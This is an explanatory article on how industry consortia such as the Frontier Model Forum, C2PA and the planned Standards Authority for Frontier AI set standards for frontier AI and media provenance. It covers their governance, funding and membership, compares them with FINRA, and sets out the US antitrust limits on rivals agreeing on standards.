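# Private industry consortia as standard-setters for frontier AI and media provenance

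## What industry consortia are and how they differ from formal standards bodies

An industry consortium is a body that companies form to write shared rules or technical specifications outside the national and international standards organisations that governments recognise. For example, the World Wide Web Consortium publishes the specifications for web pages, and a group of computer and chip makers wrote the one for the USB plug. Companies now also form consortia for artificial intelligence (AI). The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a trade body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, writes safety practices for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) writes the specification for Content Credentials, which are signed records attached to a picture, video or sound file that state how its maker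 produced and edited it. In September 2026, news outlets reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning another body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

The members of these groups compete with one another, and the groups' rules affect people who did not help write them. A newspaper reader may rely on a C2PA label to judge a photograph. A government official may have to decide whether a developer tested a dangerous model properly using only the industry's own account of proper testing.

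### Kinds of standard

A standard is an agreed way of making, doing, describing or measuring something, written down so that different people can do it the same way. The US government's working definition comes from *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), in which the White House Office of Management and Budget instructs federal agencies on their use of private standards. The definition covers rules and guidelines for products and processes, test methods, labelling requirements and formats for exchanging information, so guidance on how to test an AI model can count as a standard. It excludes professional standards of personal conduct and codes of ethics, including a company's statement of ethical principles.

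Much confusion about AI standards comes from treating very different documents as the same thing. A technical specification is exact enough that two companies with no contact can build products that work together. If a camera maker follows the C2PA specification, a software firm can read the camera's record and check the signature. The check has a definite result because any change to the file or its record breaks the cryptographic link between them, as C2PA's *FAQs* explain.

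A best-practice document recommends a way of working. It might advise developers to test, with outside biologists, whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. Two developers could follow that advice in good faith, run quite different tests and reach different conclusions about similar models, and an inspector would struggle to fail either of them. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) mostly writes documents of this kind, and it lists identifying best practices and supporting standards development as the first of its three mandates.

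MLCommons, a consortium best known for measuring the speed of AI hardware, publishes a benchmark called AILuminate that grades chatbots in five steps from "poor" to "excellent", according to how often they give unsafe answers to a large set of hazardous prompts. MLCommons sets most of the steps by comparison with reference models, so a middle grade means that a chatbot does about as well as others already available. A buyer could easily mistake that grade for a finding that the chatbot is safe.

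In certification, somebody examines a product or an organisation against set requirements and vouches for the result. The Office of Management and Budget classes certification as a form of conformity assessment, along with laboratory testing, inspection and a supplier's own declaration that its product complies. The office expresses no general preference among these methods, so a claim to meet a standard can rest on anything from an independent audit to the supplier's own statement. Accreditation is a further assessment of whether the assessors are competent. C2PA runs its own certification scheme, the C2PA Conformance Program, alongside its specification.

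The type of document also affects how much trust a regulator should place in it. The Office of Management and Budget advises agencies that mainly empirical standards, such as methods of measurement, ordinarily need less scrutiny than those based on less objective factors. A method for counting a chatbot's unsafe answers is mostly empirical. A capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a developer promises more testing or stronger safeguards, is much less so, because whoever sets it must decide how much risk the public should bear.

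### How a formal body makes a standard

The best-known formal bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their members are national standards organisations, one per country, through which companies take part. A committee of experts writes a draft, and the national members circulate it for comment and then vote. At ISO the main ballot on a draft lasts twelve weeks. The draft passes if two-thirds of the countries participating in the committee approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, works in a similar way and also writes standards at the European Commission's request to support EU law.

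The United States leaves most drafting of standards to private organisations, which the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits. ANSI requires these organisations to sort participants into categories, including at least producers, users and general interest. The historical limit for any one category is one-third of the voting group for a safety standard and half for any other standard. A group that exceeds these limits must seek more participants to correct the balance. Before approving a draft, the committee must either accept each written objection or explain in writing why it rejects it. A voting group made up only of AI developers would fail the one-third rule, since all of them are producers.

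Federal policy condenses this tradition into five attributes. A body whose process has all five makes what the government calls voluntary consensus standards:

- Openness: any interested party can take part on non-discriminatory terms, and outsiders can see how the process works.
- Balance: a broad range of parties has a meaningful part in the work, and no single interest dominates the decisions.
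- Due process: the body publishes its procedures, gives adequate notice of meetings, allows time to study drafts, lets participants see one another's objections and resolves conflicts impartially.
- Appeals: a participant who thinks the body has broken its procedures can take the complaint to an impartial process.
- Consensus: the participants reach general agreement, which need not be unanimous, after fair consideration of comments and objections.

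The Office of Management and Budget adds the condition that if a standard includes patented technology, the body must have clear rules under which the owners license it to everyone without discrimination, either free or for a reasonable royalty.

These attributes concern procedure, and a body could satisfy all of them and still write a weak standard. The same circular therefore separately directs agencies to consider how much a standard protects public health and safety, how clear its language is and whether an agency could enforce it. The attributes matter because federal agencies must use voluntary consensus standards instead of standards the government writes for itself, unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. Agencies may use other private standards where no suitable consensus standard exists, so the government can still adopt the work of a consortium that lacks some of the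 attributes, though that consortium starts from a weaker position.

### Why companies choose a consortium

One of the fullest defences of consortia against these criteria is *Response of Andrew Updegrove to Request for Comments* (Updegrove, 2014), which a Boston lawyer sent to the Office of Management and Budget while it was revising the circular. In it, he objected to a draft that favoured standards from bodies with the five attributes. Updegrove had represented more than 100 standards organisations, most of them consortia, so he had a professional interest in the outcome. He also knew how consortia ran and was frank about their shortcomings.

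Consortia almost always publish their standards free of charge, he wrote, whereas many formal bodies get part of their income from selling theirs. Virtually all consortia raise money by charging a membership fee to anyone who wants to help write the standard. On balance, he saw little point in bringing non-technical people into working groups on information technology and doubted that they would come. Members usually discuss objections in meetings, calls and emails, then vote, without the written replies that formal procedure requires. He believed that few consortia had a formal appeals process, though in many of them the board or a committee reviews whether a working group followed the rules before the standard goes forward.

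Companies most often cite speed as their reason for accepting these gaps. Updegrove says consortia arose in the early 1980s partly because formal bodies were so slow, and that handling objections in writing was one cause of the delay. He estimated that a formal appeals stage alone would add weeks to months. These are a practitioner's impressions, and there is no measured comparison of how long the two routes take from start to finish. He also conceded that formal bodies in information and communications technology had become much faster by 2014. The claim that consortia are quicker is plausible, but weaker now than in 1985.

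Updegrove counted nearly 1,000 consortia formed over the thirty years to 2012, almost all in information and communications technology, and wrote that a week rarely passed without the announcement of another. For most of that period, he said, the information technology industry went to consortia first when it needed a new standard.

Control over scope largely explains why there are so many consortia. Founders of a new body can put all their resources into one goal, while a project that joins an existing organisation must follow its rules and compete with its other projects for attention. Founders can also choose their own patent terms. Groups working on web standards often require members to give up royalties, and C2PA does the same, so companies can use its specification without joining or paying a licence fee. A consortium can also register a trademark, run a testing programme and pay for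 publicity, much of which formal bodies tend to leave to others.

The same control gives the founders a head start over rivals, because the companies that define a new body's scope usually build its standards on technology they have already developed and often patented. Updegrove presented this as an advantage for the United States, because American multinationals had led the formation of nearly all consortia. It also gives smaller competitors and foreign governments reason to look closely at who wrote the first draft.

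His defence is weakest for frontier AI. Updegrove accepted that strict balance rules "may make good sense in the context of safety and health standards", and his preferred remedy, deleting the government's preference, made an exception for those standards too. The case for letting technical people settle matters among themselves is strong for a file format, because a bad format mostly hurts the companies that adopt it. It is much weaker when the question is whether a model might help someone release a pathogen, because the people at risk are then the public, whom no member company represents.

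### The bodies at work on AI and media provenance

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a non-profit trade body that concentrates on severe risks to public safety and security from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Amazon and Meta joined its four founders in 2024. Members fund it through fees, and a board of their representatives oversees it. The FMF identifies best practices, supports research on AI safety, and passes information between companies, governments and academics. For membership purposes, it defines a frontier model as one that outperforms, on a range of standard benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities, every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. A model that qualifies one year can therefore fail to qualify the next.

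C2PA is a project of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software and standards work for many industries. It writes a technical specification that covers images, video, audio and documents. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which Adobe launched in 2019, promotes Content Credentials to publishers, camera makers and software companies and supplies them with free software. The two names often appear together in press releases, but a company can belong to the Initiative without having a vote on C2PA's specification.

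SAFA was still a plan when the press described it. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, had proposed a US-backed standards body for frontier AI in July 2026 (ETV Bharat, *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027*, 2026). He compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on such a body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

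Speed and control do not fully explain this choice, because the companies first wanted federal involvement. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the federal version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. As reported, SAFA would have neither federal approval of its rules nor mandatory membership. FINRA has both, since its rules generally need approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, and brokers who deal with the public must, with few exceptions, belong to it.

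SAFA would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself or how to divide the work with the government's testing centre, according to 李, who summarised the original report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The group expected to leave Meta and many developers of openly released models out of the first round of assessments, though they could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, so Meta would come under them unwillingly.

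Large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, and its members also include civil society groups, universities and news organisations. It publishes guidance on synthetic media and on releasing powerful models. It comes closer to the federal idea of balance than the FMF does, though its guidance is also voluntary. MLCommons, the source of the chatbot grades, draws its members from companies and universities and writes benchmarks, which are sets of tasks for comparing systems. The Coalition for Secure AI, formed in 2024, develops guidance and tools for protecting AI systems against attack. It works under OASIS Open, an older standards consortium that already had rules for technical committees.

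Anyone deciding whether to join or rely on one of these bodies needs to know who writes the rules, who checks compliance, and what happens to those who ignore them. At the FMF, member companies oversee the writing, and none of its three mandates covers inspecting or penalising members. C2PA's members write its specification, and its conformance programme evaluates products that apply. A product that fails cannot obtain a signing certificate from an issuer on the coalition's trust list, so checking tools that use the list will not treat its signatures as coming from an approved source. A company that attaches no credentials faces no penalty from C2PA. Stan notes that SAFA's three planners had not yet set out its enforcement powers.

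## Founding a consortium and deciding who governs it

The founders of a consortium must decide what legal form it takes, who may join, who pays, who votes, who owns the documents and patents, and whether anyone outside the member companies has a say. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) and C2PA made nearly opposite choices on several of these points, largely because they do different jobs. The FMF writes advice for a few developers of very capable models. C2PA needs cameras, editing programs and websites from many companies to read one another's records, so it has good reason to admit as many companies as it can.

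### Legal form

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is exempt from US income tax under section 501(c)(6) of the tax code, which covers business leagues, chambers of commerce and trade associations. Organisations of this type may not pay profits to their members, but they exist to advance the interests of a line of business, whereas a charity must serve the public. They can also lobby much more freely than charities. The FMF states that it does not lobby and that its safety work benefits the public. These commitments are voluntary, and its members remain free to lobby for themselves.

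Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic, a company that makes tools for verifying photographs, founded C2PA in 2021 as a project of the Joint Development Foundation, a non-profit in the Linux Foundation family. The Joint Development Foundation gives new groups a legal structure and standard agreements on membership and patents. Competitors can then start technical work without first negotiating their own governing rules, though they must accept the host's framework.

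Using an existing organisation's legal structure suits a group whose main product is a specification. A separate organisation makes more sense if the group will hire its own staff, hold members' confidential information or give out money. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has an executive director, Chris Meserole, and manages a research fund. It also manages a 2025 agreement under which members exchange information about weaknesses in their models, threats against them and dangerous capabilities.

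### Who may join

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists three conditions for membership. A firm must prove that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier AI models or deploy them at scale. It must have a record of safety, which it can show through documentation, safety reviews, research and evaluation. It must also clearly intend to contribute to the Forum. The published criteria set no minimum contribution of money, staff or research, so a member could meet this last condition while contributing much less than the others.

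The Frontier Model Forum's membership boundary comes from its definition of a frontier model, which uses a twelve-month comparison. The Forum deliberately made that definition wider than the current state of the art so that more companies able to contribute could join. Developers somewhat less than a year behind the leaders can therefore qualify, but careful developers two years behind cannot. Universities and independent testing groups cannot join either, however much they know about safety.

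The condition on safety records lets the FMF refuse a company that wants the reputation without doing the work. But applying it requires judgement, and officials from rival companies oversee the organisation that makes the judgement. A founder could reduce this problem by publishing what counts as an adequate record and letting rejected applicants appeal to someone outside the membership.

C2PA has no comparable technical threshold for membership. Camera makers, chip designers, publishers and software companies all have a use for its specification, which becomes more useful to each of them as others adopt it. For example, a signed photograph helps a reader only if the reader's browser or news app can check the signature. C2PA sorts its members into tiers, with the steering committee at the top. Any company can use the specification without joining, but members also get to help write the next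 version.

### Who pays

The Frontier Model Forum, which is funded by members' fees, reported operating revenue of $2 million for its 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025. If its six members paid equal shares, each share of the 2025 revenue would be $500,000, and losing one member would cut the budget by a sixth. The Forum spent 55% of its total on programmes in 2024 and 61% in 2025, while administration fell from 42% to 35%. The rest went to development.

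That budget can support meetings, drafting and a small staff, but not a large testing laboratory. When Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an AI standards body, he argued that its funding would have to be "substantial" to pay for first-rate technical staff and enough computing power for large-scale testing.

The $12 million AI Safety Fund, which pays for outside research, is larger than the FMF's annual revenue. The FMF's four founding companies set it up in late 2023 with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. It gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The FMF has managed the fund directly since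 then. Some of the grants pay for tests of dangerous capabilities in models like those the members sell, so the choice of researchers is now closer to the companies whose products they study.

Like most consortia, C2PA gives its specification away, so its members pay to write a document that others use free. Free access spreads the specification quickly, but it also lets a large company benefit for years without contributing.

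### Who votes

The FMF's operating board has one official from each member company: Nicole Foster of Amazon Web Services, Michael Sellitto of Anthropic, Owen Larter of Google DeepMind, Polina Zvyagina of Meta, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft and Sasha Baker of OpenAI. It has no outside members. Four of the six officials have policy or global affairs in their job titles, and none has a title in safety research. Technical staff contribute through the FMF's working groups, while the board oversees the organisation.

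A steering committee governs C2PA, and most C2PA members do not sit on it. In 2024, four large developers of generative AI, Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta, joined the founding companies on the committee. By the end of that year, every member of the FMF except Anthropic had a seat, five of the six in all. The same few companies can therefore influence both the safety advice for frontier models and the labels on the images those models produce, although they share the C2PA committee with camera makers and media companies.

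### Who owns the patents and the text

A technical specification can lock its users into paying for a patent. For example, a company might help write a method for attaching a signature to compressed video while holding a patent on part of that method. Once camera makers have built the method into millions of devices, they cannot easily switch, and the company can demand a high price for a licence. Lawyers call a patent "essential" when nobody can follow the specification without using the invention.

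Consortia ask members to commit to licensing terms for their essential patents when they join or when work begins, before anyone knows how valuable the specification will become. Some accept a promise to license on reasonable terms, which allows royalties, while C2PA's members give up royalties. Royalty-free licensing matters most to publishers of free software, who cannot collect a fee from each user to pass on to a patent owner.

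The promise binds only the companies that make it. An outsider with a relevant patent can still ask for payment or sue, so founders have another reason to recruit the main owners of technology in the field. C2PA publishes the text of its specification under a Creative Commons licence, so others may copy and adapt it if they give credit.

Patents matter less at the FMF because its documents recommend ways to test and protect models, which a developer can usually follow without using a patented invention. Control of the wording matters more, because the FMF decides when to revise a document that a company or regulator may already be citing.

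### Who speaks for outsiders

When Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the FMF in July 2023, they promised an advisory board with varied backgrounds and perspectives to help guide its strategy. The FMF's latest annual report names an executive director and the six company officials, but no advisory board. The FMF's description of its governance doesn't list one either, so any board that exists has no visible role.

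External biosafety experts joined staff from the Frontier Model Forum's members in regular working meetings, which the Forum credits with informing three of its briefs on biological risk. Such consultation can improve a document considerably, but it does not let the experts block one or publish an objection when the members reject their advice.

C2PA involves some organisations from outside the technology industry. The BBC helped found it, and WITNESS, a human rights group that helps people use video to document abuses, has taken part in its work on possible harms. Neither can speak for everyone who will rely on the labels. A photographer in a dangerous place, for instance, may care more about keeping her identity out of the file than about proving who took the picture.

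Hassabis suggested a stronger arrangement for frontier AI, with independent technical experts and open-source representatives on the board itself. Board seats give outsiders influence over budgets and appointments as well as draft standards. Their independence would still depend on who could appoint and remove them, which he did not specify.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI: from a federal plan to a private one

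The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) began as a proposal that gave government a larger role. In July 2026, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* called for a US standards body under federal oversight, funded mostly by industry. The body would write test methods and work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on national security. It would also choose a set of benchmarks and define a frontier model as one that passed certain thresholds on them. The rules would cover any such model, open or closed, from an American or foreign developer. Weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

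Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Hassabis wanted the government to require any frontier model on the US market to pass the tests once they had proved reliable. He expected the body to revise its tests perhaps every quarter. Developers would help design the early tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them private so that nobody could tune a model to the questions. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

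According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis had heard "very positive" noises from the Trump administration and wanted his proposed watchdog running before the end of the year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, instead favoured a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from its first day to block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

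The White House was reviewing a version of the idea based on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organisation, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been involved in developing it. By 21 July, Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that support was building, but also asked whether the idea was any good.

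Accounts of why that plan stalled differ in emphasis. Stan points to the draft order's weak support inside the administration. According to 李's summary of The Information's reporting, the trouble began when Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed the idea. Both accounts could be true, since the executives' objections may have reduced officials' support for the draft. Both also derive from the same reporting, based on unnamed sources, so their agreement adds little evidence.

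The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government went further, according to 李. Congress was moving slowly ahead of the November elections. The companies were already in talks, which The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* dated to before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. Twelve days later, The Information reported that the three companies had decided to go ahead alone.

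### What SAFA would do, and for whom

Besides setting standards and certifying auditors, SAFA would support outside testers and spell out how developers should carry out safety promises they had already made, according to 李. For example, an auditor can do little to check a promise to test a model "thoroughly" before release until someone specifies which tests must be run, on which version of the model, and with what result.

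The working group was also looking for a chief executive, a chair and scientific advisers. Its candidates for the leadership included four people from politics and business:

- Sriram Krishnan, a former AI policy adviser to the Trump administration
- Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden
- Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state
- David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and venture capitalist

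ETV Bharat reported that the companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive and had also contacted Prabhakar. The companies had not yet formally contacted others on the list, and it was unclear whether every candidate remained under consideration.

The group considered Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano for scientific adviser. Barnes founded and runs METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Christiano sat on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, and advised the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing centre. He would bring rare expertise, but he would also have ties to a company under assessment and to an agency whose work SAFA might duplicate. A new body needs written rules to handle such conflicts.

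Choosing which models to assess could affect competition as much as the tests themselves. SAFA would write the benchmarks used to decide whether a model needs assessment, but the planners had not settled how membership would work. The plan to leave Meta and many open-model developers out of the first round departs from Hassabis's proposal, which treated open and closed models the same once they reached the threshold. If an open model matches a closed one on dangerous capabilities, there is no safety reason to assess only the closed one. An open release is also harder to reverse because people keep their copies.

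According to 李, some people in the industry worried instead that SAFA would raise a barrier to entry and keep rivals, especially open-model developers, out of writing the standards. Those developers might avoid the first assessments but later face rules they had no part in drafting. The Straits Times reported that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, had already accused the large American developers of forming a "cartel". A person who had worked on the FMF said that companies and officials sometimes create a new institution to answer public worry without solving the problem that caused it.

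### SAFA and the government's testing centre

CAISI, part of the Department of Commerce, already tests some frontier models. In June 2026, President Trump also ordered a voluntary system of federal review before models are released, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). SAFA's planners therefore had to explain what a private body would add. Some members of the working group doubted that CAISI had enough resources for increasingly complicated tests and wanted SAFA to run evaluations in addition to the government's.

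Leadership changes at CAISI could not have helped. Chris Fall resigned as director in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and Arvind Raman was to take over (Mullick, 2026, *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump’s AI safety chief*).

A private body could pay higher salaries and buy more computing power than a small government office. CAISI, however, answers to elected officials and does not depend on the companies for its budget. One workable division would have SAFA write and run routine tests, while CAISI checked a sample of the results and handled tests that need classified information. This would increase testing without letting the companies make the final judgment on their own models.

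### SAFA's status in December 2026

The detailed accounts of SAFA date from late September and describe a plan. An online aggregator reported a formal launch in October, but no charter, membership list or company statement supports that report. As of December, it is safer to describe SAFA as a planned body.

Meanwhile, on 29 September, Trump and six technology companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a separate one-page voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates they later set for carrying it out, including the end of 2026 for hiring an external auditor. Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had opposed a new regulator, thus made promises directly to the White House. The Accord also weakens SAFA's position, because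 companies can hire auditors under it before SAFA has certified any.

### How SAFA differs from FINRA

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. It writes and enforces rules for brokers, monitors the markets daily for manipulation and insider trading, licenses securities professionals and resolves disputes (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). SAFA is also a private body with industry money, but FINRA's authority comes from its place under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

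The clearest difference is membership. FINRA membership is compulsory for nearly all brokers who deal with the public, so a firm that leaves must give up that business. A developer that disliked a SAFA test result could resign, stop paying fees and keep selling its model. A private body with voluntary membership therefore risks losing members whenever it makes a strict decision.

The SEC's control over FINRA's rules also lets outsiders challenge them. The SEC publishes proposed rules for comment, and brokers, investors and consumer groups can argue against them before an agency that does not depend on FINRA's members for money. Without a similar review, SAFA's members could adopt a weak standard, or one that suited their own products, and competitors could not ask a regulator to change it.

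FINRA can fine a firm, suspend it or bar it from the industry, and the firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. SAFA's planners had not set out its penalties or a way to challenge its decisions. Appeals would protect small developers if large customers ever required SAFA's approval before buying, which could happen without any law. A bank, for example, might refuse to buy a model that SAFA had failed.

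Hassabis's original plan would have filled some of these gaps over time, because federal oversight would have come first and compulsory assessment later. SAFA as reported keeps the industry funding and the voluntary opening stage, but it has no supervisor for the move to compulsory assessment. Legislation or an executive order could add a supervisor later. Until then, SAFA would be more like the FMF, with added powers to certify auditors and perhaps run tests, than like FINRA.

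| Decision | FMF | C2PA | SAFA, as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Firms with frontier models, a safety record and an intention to contribute | Companies and other organisations across the media and technology industries | Undecided |
| Who governs | Six officials, one from each member | Steering committee of member organisations | Undecided; the three companies are considering leaders |
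| Who writes the rules | Members and staff, with advice from outside experts | Members | SAFA, on terms its founders have yet to publish |
| Who decides which models or products to assess | Nobody; the FMF does not inspect members | Companies that apply for conformance | SAFA, through its own benchmarks |
| What happens after a failure | No penalty | The product cannot get a certificate from an issuer on the trust list | Undecided |
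| Whether a regulator approves the rules | No | No | No |

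## What rival companies may lawfully agree on

Under competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, rival companies are generally supposed to decide separately what to make, when to sell it and at what price. A consortium lets rivals decide some things together. Courts and regulators accept this because joint standards often help customers, as a common format for signed photographs does. Shared test methods would let buyers compare AI models, and a developer that learns of a new attack from a rival can fix its own model before anyone tries the attack on it.

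Standard-setting meetings also give competitors a chance to limit what they sell or to disadvantage companies that aren't members. Legality therefore depends on what members agreed, how they agreed it and how it affects everyone else.

### How a standard can harm competition

Members can use a standard to restrict output. If every leading developer agrees to release models less often, customers wait longer for better products. Members also lose an ordinary business reason to release early, because they no longer have to fear that another member will overtake them.

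A standard can also shut out a rival, even when no law requires anyone to follow it. If hospitals buy only approved devices, whoever controls approval decides which manufacturers can sell to hospitals.

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a less obvious danger in 1983. A company can profit from a rule that costs it money, as long as the rule costs its rivals more. If a standard requires $20 million of outside testing for each new model, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue to test one model, while a start-up with $40 million spends half. The start-up may have to raise its prices, sell itself or give up, and the large developer picks up its customers. If the large developer was already running the tests, the standard costs it nothing extra.

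Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) applied this argument to a proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to place independent evaluators permanently inside AI companies. Anthropic would accept the evaluators voluntarily and ask governments to require its competitors to do the same. The article argued that Anthropic's voluntary expense would become an advantage once the law bound everyone. It borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists", which describes alliances between people who support a rule on moral grounds and people who profit from it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* also argued that only established companies could easily bear the burden.

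The argument is a good reason to examine who pays for a rule, but it doesn't mean the rule is unnecessary. A dangerous model from a small company could do as much damage as one from a large company, so exempting every small company would leave a gap. Better questions are whether a cheaper test would provide the same safety and whether the rule exempts developers whose models cannot cause the harm. Hassabis's plan for a federal standards body included such an exemption.

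### How US courts judge agreements between rivals

The main US provision is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts have long read it as banning only unreasonable restraints, and they use two approaches to decide which restraints are unreasonable.

Courts treat some agreements as illegal per se, meaning illegal in themselves. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists price fixing, dividing up markets, rigging bids and restricting output. Once a plaintiff proves such an agreement, the companies cannot defend it by showing that the price was fair or the motive good. Courts judge other agreements under the rule of reason, examining the market and the agreement's purpose and effects, and weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Most standard-setting comes under the rule of reason, because a standard can create a product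 or a comparison that customers could not otherwise have.

A company that acts alone makes no agreement, so Section 1 does not apply. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes a November 2026 post in which Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic could do this on its own, but if it had promised OpenAI a six-week delay in return for the same promise, the legal question would have been much harder.

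Companies that agree to limit competition cannot expect a court to accept the defence that competition is too dangerous for their industry. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Companies can still argue that a safety standard improves competition, for instance by giving buyers reliable information about quality.

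A company that injures others by breaking these rules owes them three times their actual losses. Customers can bring class actions, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials decide not to. Felstead argues that the prospect of such lawsuits discourages cooperation even where the companies might eventually win, because a general counsel has to consider years of litigation as well as the final judgment.

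### What went wrong in Hydrolevel and Allied Tube

In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held a standards body responsible for what its volunteers did. Forty-six states had adopted the society's safety code for boilers. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for a device that shuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. A smaller rival, Hydrolevel, sold a version with a time delay and won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller.

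One of McDonnell & Miller's vice-presidents was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues worked with the subcommittee's chairman on a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay complied. ASME's staff passed the letter to the same chairman, who drafted the reply. The reply, on ASME's letterhead, implied that such devices were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then used it to turn customers against Hydrolevel.

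ASME argued that it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The Court held it liable anyway, because customers reasonably took the reply as ASME's own and only ASME could stop its officials from misusing its name. ASME had let someone with an interest in the answer write it, and nobody independent checked it before it went out. A body that publishes interpretations of an AI safety standard could make the same mistake if it let one developer's employee decide whether a rival's test complied.

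*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a vote on a model electrical code that the National Fire Protection Association publishes and many state and local governments adopt. Indian Head made plastic pipe for electrical wiring and proposed that the code permit plastic as well as steel. An expert panel approved the proposal, which then needed approval at the association's annual meeting. Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel pipe, and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it. The companies spent more than $100,000 on the recruits' fees and expenses, told them where to sit and directed their votes with walkie-talkies and hand signals. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

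Indian Head appealed within the association, which let the vote stand because the steel companies had got round its rules without breaking them. The jury put Indian Head's losses at $3.8 million, before the damages were tripled. Indian Head had sued Allied Tube, not the association, but the association's procedure was clearly weak, because anyone could buy a vote for the price of membership and no rule stopped one industry from buying hundreds.

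Allied Tube argued that it had been trying to influence legislation, since governments adopted the code. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, companies are generally free to lobby for laws that hurt their competitors. The Supreme Court refused to extend that freedom to a private association whose members had commercial interests in the outcome. So the developers planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) may lobby Congress for a strict testing law, even one that suits them. But if they write the same requirement into a private standard and their customers start to enforce it, rivals can challenge them in court.

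### Reduced damages for joint ventures and standards bodies

Congress has lowered the antitrust risk of some joint work. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 covered research ventures. Congress extended it to production in 1993, renaming it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA), and to standards organisations in 2004 through the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act.

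The NCRPA requires courts to judge covered work under the rule of reason. If a group also notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of starting, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages for conduct that the notice describes. A group that caused $10 million in losses would owe $10 million instead of $30 million, plus interest and legal costs. A court can still order the group to stop.

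The 2004 extension covers organisations whose process has the five attributes that federal agencies look for in a voluntary consensus standard. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) would struggle to qualify, since it admits only frontier developers and fills its board with their officials. C2PA is more open, but it would also need an adequate appeals process and a balance of interests in its decisions. Even when an organisation qualifies, the law protects it and not the companies whose employees sit on its committees, so it would not have helped McDonnell & Miller.

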